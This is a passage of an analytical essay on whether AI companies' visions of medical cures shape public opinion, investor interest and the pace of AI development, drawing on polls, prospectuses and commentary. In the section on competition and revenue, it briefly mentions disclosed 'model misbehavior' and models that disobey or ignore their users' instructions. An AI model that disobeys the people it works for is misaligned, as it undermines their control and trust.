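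Researchers could test the effect of benefit visions directly by giving one group a summary of Amodei's forecasts and another group an unrelated text, then asking both whether AI is developing too fast. If 64 percent of the second group said yes, as in AP-NORC's September poll, the study would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 9,000 in each, so an ordinary poll could easily miss an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

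Much of the hostility to AI in 2026 comes from complaints that promises about medicine don't address. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes the backlash partly to data centres' demands on local resources, and says fears about electricity bills and jobs made AI a central issue in the midterm elections. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said the public was already turning against data centres and AI companies before this anger combined with fear of uncontrolled AI. That may help explain Coxon's large audience. Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023.

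A cure that might arrive in the 2030s does little to make up for a higher electricity bill today. An actual cure could have more effect. Khan thinks an AI company that helps cure a long-standing disease would gain much more trust from consumers.

Amodei has himself linked cures to public trust. In a clip that circulated in November 2026, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would become "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He added that the company that gets the risks right would have "the license to operate", because society would trust it to deliver the benefits properly. In this version of the argument, being careful earns a company trust, and the cures are a reason to want a trustworthy company to go ahead. The blogger Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, called it the most compelling justification of Anthropic's approach he had seen, but he doubted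 that it would work because he expected too much gloom to make people distrust every AI company. Reece is only one reader, but his reaction shows that someone can find the vision persuasive without expecting the public to trust the company.

### Competition, revenue and the appeal of danger

Competition alone could explain the labs' speed, without any vision of AI's benefits. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* argues that each week a company waits, its rivals could win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. It cites OpenAI's decision to release its Astra model although outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

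The race also began before the recent essays. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years before Altman or Amodei published the first of them. But DeepMind had promised to "solve intelligence" long before ChatGPT, so visions of AI's benefits already existed when the race began. Such visions may have mattered more when the labs had little revenue and needed people to believe in a distant goal.

Warnings may also attract capital, because investors may see promise in a technology powerful enough to end humanity. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus of both existential risks and "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Quartz thought Amodei's January 2026 essay on risk was partly an advertisement for Anthropic as the company that worries openly. The blogger Alberto, however, considers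 Amodei mostly honest and notes that he called for safety regulation long before he had much power to bring it about.

A warning can be sincere and still attract investors, but some warnings should put them off, because a company may struggle to sell a model that disobeys its users. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's disclosures about "model misbehavior" gave ordinary investors good reason to question whether the company could keep growing. Researchers could show investors different versions of a prospectus to test whether warnings attract money because they suggest that a model is powerful. If they do, a warning about the model's hacking skill should raise the price investors would pay, while a warning that it ignores instructions should lower it.

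The success of Anthropic's public offering is not evidence for one of these explanations over another, because buyers saw the promised cures, the warnings and the revenue growth in the same document.

### From attitudes to the pace of development

Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests he didn't describe AI's benefits simply to defend speed, though it doesn't show how other people used his essay in the two years before that call. Like the people who want to stop frontier development, he thinks it is moving too fast, but he still gives AI's benefits as one of his three reasons for rejecting a pause.

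The growth in public concern is also ambiguous evidence. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed close to that level through mid-2025. The increase therefore came before Altman's and Amodei's essays. The essays did not end the concern, but they could have kept it from growing.

Even if benefit visions are proven to change attitudes, they might not change the pace of development. Hesitant engineers who join a lab because of such a vision may only replace others who would have done the job just as well. A vision that reduces public support for a pause does not speed up the labs if Congress would not have passed one anyway. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", an argument about rivalry that does not depend on any promise of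 cures.

Direct evidence that visions of AI's benefits affect the pace of development may not exist. It would have to come from the people who set that pace, for example in board minutes showing that directors rejected a delay because it would harm patients, or in a lawmaker's account of voting against a limit for that reason. Evaluators embedded in the labs could look for such records and check whether the same directors mentioned a competitor's release date more often than patients.
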